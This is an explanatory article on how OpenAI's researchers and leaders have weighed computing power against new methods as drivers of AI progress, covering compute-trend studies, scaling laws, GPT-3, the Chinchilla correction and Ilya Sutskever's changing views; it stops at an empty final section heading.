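# How OpenAI's researchers and leaders have viewed compute versus ideas, 2015 to 2026

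## How did OpenAI measure the growth of compute and of ideas?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its researchers and leaders have long measured, and argued over, how much progress in AI comes from computing power (more and faster chips, running for longer) and how much comes from ideas (new methods, neural network designs and ways of training). Laboratories usually change both at once, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The split affects what a laboratory should buy and how soon a rival with fewer chips can catch up. In 2018 and 2020, OpenAI staff published two studies that tried to quantify each source of progress.

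A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Researchers count that text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and call the model's prediction error its loss. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model tries tasks and its parameters change according to how the attempts score. The computing power a finished model uses while it works on a problem, for instance to reason for longer, is called test-time compute. Generalisation is how well a model does on cases unlike those in its training.

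Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, or more loosely the chips that perform them. In its early studies, OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

### Counting compute

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, the first of the two studies. They named three drivers of progress: algorithmic innovation, data and compute. They measured only compute, because the other two are hard to track. Specifically, they estimated the compute used to train a single model, which they thought was more likely than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre to track how powerful the best systems were. They chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and for which there was enough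 public information to make an estimate.

OpenAI's researchers estimated the compute used to train a model in two ways. They preferred to count the operations in the network directly. When they couldn't, they multiplied the number of chips by the days they ran and their peak speed, then took about a third of the result, on the assumption that the chips did useful work at about a third of their peak. Both methods work for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks.

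By the first method, training ran through 1.2 million images 90 times. Each image needed about 0.75 billion add-and-multiply steps, which count as two operations each, and learning from an image costs about three times as much as merely classifying it:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

Amodei and Hernandez gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days; the small gap presumably comes from rounding in the printed inputs. By the second method, two graphics chips with a peak of 0.00158 petaflop/s each ran for five to six days:

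2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

They reported this one as 0.0058, which is within 10% of the other result. They were aiming only for a factor of two or three.

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, was at the other end of the graph. It used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which is between 320,000 and 345,000 times AlexNet's compute, depending on which AlexNet figure is used. OpenAI's published headline was a 300,000-fold rise with a doubling time of 3.4 months. These figures are consistent, since a 300,000-fold rise takes about 18.2 doublings, or 62 months at that rate, which is close to the time between the two systems. Moore's law, under which chip density doubles roughly every two years, would have given about a sixfold rise over the same period.

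Faster chips therefore explain little of the growth. Amodei and Hernandez attribute most of it to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most large results used one to eight graphics chips. Some of the growth in compute depended on ideas, because using far more than a hundred chips took new techniques, such as training on huge batches of examples at once and automated searches over network designs.

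"AI and Compute" also listed important results that had needed very little compute. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, while AlphaGo Zero used about 21,000 times as much that year. Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting parameters, took less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days. According to the study, massive compute "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms". The study measured the growth of compute, but not how much of AI's progress that growth had caused.

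OpenAI's researchers thought it would be a mistake to feel sure that the trend would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further and told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years on existing kinds of hardware.

Ryan Carey replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018) that the trend would end because experiments would become too expensive. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of compute took between 4 and 12 years to fall tenfold. The cost of the largest experiment therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If AlphaGo Zero cost roughly $10 million, a technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain it for five or six years by spending 1% of national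 output, as it once did on the atomic bomb. Special-purpose chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey therefore estimated that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years, and he called these figures upper bounds.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel accepted the data but argued that they could point to slower progress, whereas many people took the trend as a sign that very capable systems would come sooner. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought. Such fast growth would also be harder to sustain. So if compute was a main driver of progress, the natural forecast was a slowdown, from a disappointing starting point. He pointed out that people in other fields treat this pattern as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that discoveries hold steady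 while research budgets soar. He allowed that AI might differ, for instance if abilities came quickly beyond some threshold of compute, comparable to the human brain's, but that claim would need an argument beyond the OpenAI graph.

The 3.4-month doubling time did not last, and it may never have described a single trend. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems, where Amodei and Hernandez had used 15, and found a doubling time of 5.7 months across all models from 2012 to 2022. They also saw signs of a separate group of very large models, which began around late 2015 with roughly a hundred to a thousand times the compute of ordinary models and then doubled only about every ten months. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts in the ordinary group and ends in the large one, so it makes a one-time jump look like five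 years of steady growth. Doubling every 5.7 months for 62 months gives a factor of about 1,900. Amodei and Hernandez's figure of 300,000 is about 160 times larger, a difference about the size of the jump. Sevilla and colleagues were unsure of the split because the large group had only 16 models in their main analysis.

They also cited a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which used the most compute of any model in 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as the 2017 record-holder. Growth in the record had nearly stalled soon after the OpenAI study came out.

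Growth then picked up again, at a lower rate. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months for five years after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁸ operations by late 2022, about sixty times as many as Grok 4. Brockman's forecast was therefore wrong, and Carey was right that the trend could not hold, although it ended well before anyone spent $20 billion on an experiment.

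Even the fivefold figure is partly based on guesses about what companies do in private. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute for Anthropic's models had typically been too high.

Garfinkel's case is more mixed. Compute growth slowed, as he expected, but progress in abilities has not. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model ability, and the best score has climbed 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Something besides the size of training runs was contributing to the gains, and OpenAI had tried to measure that too.

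### Counting ideas

In May 2020 Hernandez and his OpenAI colleague Tom Brown published the companion study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Progress in methods is hard to measure because researchers normally report it as higher scores, in units that differ from task to task, and rarely separate the effect of a better method from that of extra compute. Hernandez and Brown adapted an approach from classical computer science, which measures how much work an algorithm needs to solve a fixed problem. They held performance constant and tracked the fall in the compute needed to reach it. Algorithmic efficiency in this sense is the inverse of that compute.

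They fixed performance at AlexNet's level, which meant that the right label had to be among a network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the images tested from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and calculated the compute each one needed to match AlexNet by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. By 2019, EfficientNet, a Google design, needed the least compute, 44 times less than AlexNet. That is about five and a half halvings over seven years, or one roughly every 16 months. Most of the gain came from EfficientNet needing 22 times fewer passes through the images, and each pass also took half as much compute.

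The exact figure depends considerably on how the measurement was made. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the learning rate in the later networks, and this change alone often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Still, when they repeated the measurement at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, they found that the compute needed halved every 17 months, nearly the same rate.

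Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper. Training cost is the number of operations times the price of each, so the two gains multiply. With 44 times fewer operations, each at an eleventh of the price, the cost of training a model to AlexNet's level falls by a factor of about 44 × 11 = 484. OpenAI's summary, *AI and Efficiency*, compared this to inflation because the same amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, so raw totals from different years need adjusting.

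Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. To estimate its growth in the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold rise in physical compute from the earlier study by 25, the efficiency gain that ImageNet networks had reached by 2018. The result is a 7.5-million-fold increase. They described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest.

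By the two studies' figures, algorithms supplied about a fifth of the total growth and compute supplied the rest. In the 7.5-million-fold increase, compute accounts for about 18 doublings and algorithms for between four and five. Moore's law explains only about three of the 18; the rest came from higher spending and from running more chips side by side. OpenAI's summary concluded that, on tasks with heavy investment, algorithms had contributed more than "classical hardware efficiency", which is consistent with the 44-fold gain from algorithms and the 11-fold gain from hardware. But that comparison leaves out the money spent on more chips, which contributed far more than algorithms did.

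Hernandez and Brown thought a fifth too low, although they did not put it in those terms. One reason was that other tasks had moved faster than image recognition:

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Reduction in compute | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet level | AlexNet | EfficientNet | 44-fold | 2012 to 2019 |
| Images, ResNet-50 level | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | 10-fold | 4 years |
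| Translation | seq2seq | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years |
| Translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5-fold | 2 to 3 months |

The translation result is the most informative, because seq2seq was a landmark system of 2014 (its first author, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI) and the transformer was a new idea that needed little compute. The game results deserve less weight because in each case one group was improving its own recent program over a short period, when easy savings are likely to remain.

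The other reason is that the method tracks how the compute needed for an ability falls over time, and it can start only once some system has that ability. AlexNet did something in 2012 that no earlier program could do, and nobody knows how much compute it would have taken to get there by enlarging the methods of 2011, so the 44 leaves out the advance that AlexNet itself represented. Hernandez and Brown gave the example of DQN, a network from 2013 that learned to play simple video games. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute or more. One remedy they proposed was to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its compute, parameters or data, of the kind Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published that January. Researchers could then calculate how much compute an old method would have needed at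 a size nobody would pay to train.

### Newer estimates

Later studies of language models found faster gains than the earlier work on images. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which draws on more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, twice as fast as for ImageNet. But it also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That estimate includes the stages after pre-training and follows only the models that reached a given level with the least compute.

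A central figure of about sixfold a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Individual tests of AI go out of date within a year or two as models max them out, so the team stitched 38 of them together and placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relation for each model,

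C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the amount that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k without mixing in better methods, they looked at families of models that the company Meta had trained by one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b goes up by that much, log F can come down by 0.297/0.168 with capability unchanged, and e raised to that power is about 6.

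By the same numbers, better methods at fixed compute added about 0.3 units of capability a year, while the best models improved by 0.55, so roughly speaking, slightly more than half of the progress came from methods. OpenAI's figures for 2012 to 2018 imply only a fifth. The newer estimate is very uncertain, though. Ho and colleagues' range for the yearly compute saving runs from 1 (no gain) to 50, mainly because the three Meta families give different values of k. The first two imply a four- or fivefold gain and the third a twentyfold one, and the team could not explain why. "Methods" here also includes better training data. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which argues for a best guess nearer tenfold, attributes much of the gain to data.

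The formula also assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. Other experiments suggest that some methods save proportionally more as compute grows. The Epoch AI essay reports that a modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If large models behave the same way, part of the improvement attributed to ideas in the sixfold figure occurred only because laboratories were also buying more chips.

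## What did the 2020 scaling laws say about compute and ideas?

The scaling laws that Hernandez and Brown had in mind came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020). The paper showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model's size, training data and compute grow. All ten authors then worked at OpenAI, though Jared Kaplan, who led the research with Sam McCandlish, also had a post at Johns Hopkins University. They trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

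### The power laws

Each of the three curves is a power law, so multiplying the input by a given factor lowers the loss by the same percentage from any starting point. The exponent determines how large that percentage is. Each law holds only when the other two inputs do not limit the model's performance.

| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss when it doubles | Fall in loss when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
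| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The compute law, with C in petaflop/s-days and the best choice of model size for each budget, is

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

At one petaflop/s-day this gives a loss of 2.66, which means the model typically assigns a probability of about 7% to the token that comes next. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which lowers it to 2.37, or a probability of about 9%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. That number is very sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.057 before they corrected for the number of tokens their models processed at each step, and with that exponent, halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute.

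By this law, an idea that cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every size lowers the loss as much as multiplying the number of chips by that factor. A method that doubles efficiency lowers the loss by 3%, as does doubling the number of chips. Even a 44-fold saving, like the one Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, would lower a language model's loss by only 17%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, from any mix of chips and ideas.

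An idea that makes compute twice as effective is worth more to a laboratory that spends more on compute. A laboratory that spends $1 million on a training run can match the idea by spending another $1 million, but one that spends $1 billion has to spend another $1 billion. An idea that raised the scaling law's exponent would be worth even more, because its advantage would keep growing with scale. If a new method raised the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, halving the loss would take about 100,000 times the compute instead of a million times.

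Kaplan and colleagues found no such gain from changing the transformer's shape. They held the number of parameters fixed and varied the number of layers, their width and how each layer was divided internally. Changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, the shape of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2. Even a 3% difference matters, though, because under the compute law it takes about 1.8 times as much compute to make up.

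Other results in the paper indicate that ideas matter as well as compute. One is a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running memory. With the same data and the same length of text to read, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later ones. The invention of the transformer therefore mattered. The scaling laws describe what happens when researchers enlarge one good design, and they are little help in predicting how a different design would perform.

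Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use compute was also an idea, and by their own estimate a valuable one. Researchers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. The team calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped much earlier, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. They recommended using most of any new compute to make the model larger, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". With ten times the compute, a laboratory would train a model about five times larger on about twice as much data. They favoured size even though data has the larger exponent in the table. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, explains, a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

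The same advice implied that the team's laws would eventually break down. If data grows that slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. The team thought these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. The limit they had found was the supply of data, which Sutskever would later argue was running out. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, and so no good way to tell when to trust them.

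### GPT-3 as a bet on scale

OpenAI acted on the laws within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, except that some layers used only part of the preceding text. Citing the scaling laws, the team trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. They trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

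Training GPT-3 was a bet because the model was more than a hundred times larger than any in the scaling study. Its loss stayed close to the predicted curve over another hundredfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether lower loss would improve results on practical tasks, and GPT-3 showed that it did.

One of those tasks was LAMBADA, a test in which a model reads a passage and predicts its last word. Critics of scaling had pointed out that a recent doubling of model size improved the record by only 1.5 percentage points, and argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 76% without any examples in its prompt, 8 points above the previous record, and Brown and colleagues replied that scaling was "still promising". They noted that GPT-3's training data contained a significant minority of the test, but their analysis suggested that this made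 little difference.

An idea about how to pose the question then raised the score to 86%. The team showed GPT-3 several solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, so it could infer that the answer was always a single word. This format improved GPT-3's accuracy by 10% but reduced the smallest model's by almost 20%, so someone who tested the idea only on small models would have rejected it.

Larger models didn't always score higher. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 30%, while a smaller model with 11 billion parameters, trained specifically for the task, scored 37%.

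Before GPT-3 came out, half of OpenAI's staff thought that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's, was likely to arrive within 15 years. Hao (2020) reported this result of an annual employee vote in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, published in MIT Technology Review that February. The vote doesn't show whether employees expected artificial general intelligence to come from larger versions of known methods or from new ones. GPT-3 is clearer evidence that OpenAI chose to fund the larger versions.

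### The Chinchilla correction

Researchers at DeepMind later found that OpenAI's advice had put too much compute into model size and too little into data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and used each to train models of many sizes. If a model was too small, it lacked the capacity to learn more, and if it was too large, the compute ran out before it had trained on enough text. Models between these extremes had the lowest loss. All three methods showed that size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make both about three times larger.

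They tested this against Gopher, DeepMind's own model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their new model, Chinchilla, used the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla also beat Gopher by about 11 points on BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, and was much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. Some of the gain may have come from other changes, since the team had also switched to a better procedure for adjusting parameters and slightly changed how they split text into tokens. But most of it probably came from the new split between size and data, which required no extra compute. By the same rule, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3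 was trained on.

Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the formula for loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. E is a floor that the loss can't go below, because several different words can often follow the same text. Kaplan and colleagues knew that such a floor must exist but left it out of their formula. Pearce and Song (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024) give the floor as 1.7 or 1.8, depending on the fit, and the exponent for the avoidable loss above it as 0.155 or 0.178. With those exponents, ten times the compute removes 30% to 34% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes only about 50 to 90 times the compute. The figure of a million is for halving the total loss, including the part that no amount of compute could remove. Ideas also look better on this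 measure, since a method that doubles efficiency removes 10% to 12% of the avoidable loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the OpenAI researchers' error about the split on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Researchers normally lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

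Two later studies found that this was not the main cause. Pearce and Song pointed to the way Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI had counted parameters. They had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process, because this gave tidier curves. These parameters are a negligible share of a large model but can be half or more of a small one. When Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, left out the embeddings and looked only at models of the sizes OpenAI had used, they got an exponent for model size of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. As a check, they then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

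Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took a more experimental route, with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced OpenAI's result before its correction for batch size (the number of tokens processed at each step), which had given an exponent of 0.88. Then they fixed one problem at a time, on two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb |
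|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so small models needed extra data just to get through it. This made data needs seem to grow more slowly with scale than they should. The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference, and the last row of the table agrees with Chinchilla without correcting for it.

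Porian and colleagues attribute less than half of the gap to counting, while Pearce and Song attribute most of it to counting. Both studies trace the error to features of small models that matter less as models grow. OpenAI had measured small models carefully and then extrapolated the result to a model more than a hundred times larger.

### Does the value of an idea depend on scale?

Ideas and chips are interchangeable only if an idea cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues could not test this assumption, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which methods were responsible.

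They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, accounted for a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

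Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found the widening gap that Epoch AI's essay describes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The transformer appears to be an idea that changed the exponent, while the improvements to it since 2017 saved about the same factor of compute at every size the researchers tested.

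Chinchilla's split between size and data also saves more as compute grows. At the sizes OpenAI had studied, it performs about as well as OpenAI's split, so OpenAI's experiments gave little sign of how much the error would matter at larger scales. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers estimate gains of 352-fold from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla split and 2.6-fold from everything whose value does not depend on scale. These multiply to about 3,400-fold, and the first two account for 88% of the gain if it is counted in doublings. At 10¹⁶ operations, methods might have improved by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

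If this is right, measured progress in ideas can continue without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute. Its methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage keeps widening, but they don't improve when compared with a standard transformer.

However, the large numbers come from extrapolating far beyond the experiments. No model in these scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the estimate of 352. Researchers have also spent years learning to train transformers well at scale and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in the exponents in published results and found them negligible,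 but compute and methods improved together in those results. The newer experiments separate the two, so they are better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They are much weaker evidence of how large that advantage became.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. In this model, better methods help only until A reaches T, and after that they add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. But the paper also suggests another reason why the big gains came at large scale, which is that researchers developed ideas for large models because laboratories were building large models. In that case, the small gains at low compute partly reflect what researchers were looking for, and a laboratory short of chips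 might find more by looking for ideas that suit its budget.

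## How did Ilya Sutskever's view of scaling change?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and seq2seq, helped found OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. For most of that time he was one of the best-known advocates of larger networks. He now runs a laboratory with far fewer chips than OpenAI, and since late 2024 he has argued that AI needs new ideas more than scale. He had already made much of that argument in interviews while at OpenAI, but his doubt that another large increase in scale would transform what models can do is new.

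### The early bet

In 2014 Sutskever, then at Google, presented the seq2seq paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ten years later the conference gave the paper one of its two Test of Time awards (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). Sutskever spent part of his acceptance talk reviewing his old slides. A Chinese programming site published a transcript of the talk, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*.

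In 2014 Sutskever based his argument for big networks on the brain. Real neurons are slow, so whatever a person does in a fraction of a second can take only a few steps in sequence. If artificial neurons are roughly like real ones, a network with ten layers, the most his team knew how to train, should be able to do it too. He concluded that a very big network trained on a very big data set was guaranteed to succeed. In the 2024 talk he called this arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, the view that models will keep improving as researchers enlarge them and their data. The 2014 claim required both a big network and a lot of data, and his later case against pre-training is that the data has stopped growing.

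In March 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2015 he had wanted to make the biggest possible bet on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, but had no specific idea how far it would go. He had made aggressive predictions in those years, but said he might have believed them only 50%. He was recalling this eight years later, and the bet he described was on neural networks in general, which is broader than a bet on compute.

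### His views in 2023

The same interview contains his strongest statements in favour of compute, although some of them are weaker in context. In a part Patel titled "New ideas are overrated", Sutskever called coming up with whole new ideas a modest part of the work, but he was describing how researchers spend their time. He said most of it goes into understanding why a network behaved as it did, though they spend a lot of time on new ideas as well. He also said that most progress came from compute and data combined, but he was explaining why OpenAI had given up robotics, where data was very scarce.

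His answer to a question about history better shows how much he credited hardware. Patel asked what would have happened if Sutskever, his former adviser Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed that deep learning would have arrived perhaps a year later. Chips would have kept improving, networks would have become easier to train, and someone would have noticed that they worked. On this view, cheap compute makes the important ideas easy to find.

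He had reservations about scaling even then. He told Patel that text for training would run out one day and that laboratories would need other ways to improve their models by then, though the supply was "still quite good". He expected the current approach to go very far, but thought it quite likely that artificial general intelligence would take a somewhat different form, probably one that combined older ideas. He pointed out that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, and that this has a complicated relationship to reasoning. When Patel asked how many orders of magnitude of improvement could come from better algorithms, he said only that there were some.

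A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he gave another reason to expect slower scaling. Progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 had been fast because companies already owned data centres and only had to assign more of their chips to a single training run. Training runs had since become so big that further growth required new data centres, which take time to build. When the interviewer mentioned a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that larger language models were reaching their limits, Sutskever guessed Altman had meant that the age of easy scaling was over. He thought larger networks would still be better but would take a lot of effort and money, and he expected progress to come from a few big improvements and many small ones throughout the system.

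### One internet

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, after taking part in a failed attempt to remove Altman. That June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to a timeline by the forecasting company FutureSearch, SSI promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and to release nothing before it.

In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. This went further than his 2023 predictions that data would run out and that growth in compute would slow. He had a commercial interest in the claim, because SSI was asking investors to back an alternative to what the larger companies were doing.

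"Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said in his NeurIPS talk that December, as Dastin (2024) reported in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. The reason he gave was that compute keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached "peak data". According to the transcript, he listed better algorithms, better hardware and larger clusters of chips among the things that make compute grow, which is close to Hernandez and Brown's notion of effective compute. He was therefore arguing that there would be too little text for either chips or better algorithms to work on.

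Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times as much text. If the amount of text can't grow, the part of the loss that depends on data stays the same in the Chinchilla formula, and a larger model reduces only the part that depends on its size. In practice the limit is less strict, because laboratories can reuse text, buy private collections or generate more. Sutskever said the existing data would still take the field quite far.

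Sutskever's claim of "peak data" was also early according to a projection published the same week. In *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, Jones (2024) reported that training sets were more than doubling each year and would match the stock of public text around 2028. Websites were increasingly blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies, which could bring the date forward. Sutskever was later less definite about the timing. In November 2025 he said that pre-training would run out of data "at some point", and that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training.

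In the 2024 talk he listed three possible successors to pre-training that other people had speculated about: agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), synthetic data (training data that models generate) and test-time compute, for which his example was OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Generating data and reasoning for longer both use compute to make up for a shortage of text, so chips would not necessarily become less valuable even if he was right about pre-training.

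Sutskever ended this part of the talk with a graph of brain mass against body mass, both on logarithmic scales. Mammals fall close to a straight line, and so do non-human primates, but the hominids, our close extinct relatives, follow a line with a different slope, which on such a graph means a power law with a different exponent. He argued that biology shows a second way to scale, whereas AI researchers had so far scaled only the first thing they learned how to scale. *An observation on self-play* draws the same lesson from this, that researchers have found only the first of several scaling laws for machine learning.

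The graph shows that an exponent can change in evolution, but it is weak evidence that researchers can find a better one for neural networks. Sutskever's own seq2seq system used LSTMs, and the later move from LSTMs to transformers is a closer precedent. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this move changed the exponent.

### The age of research

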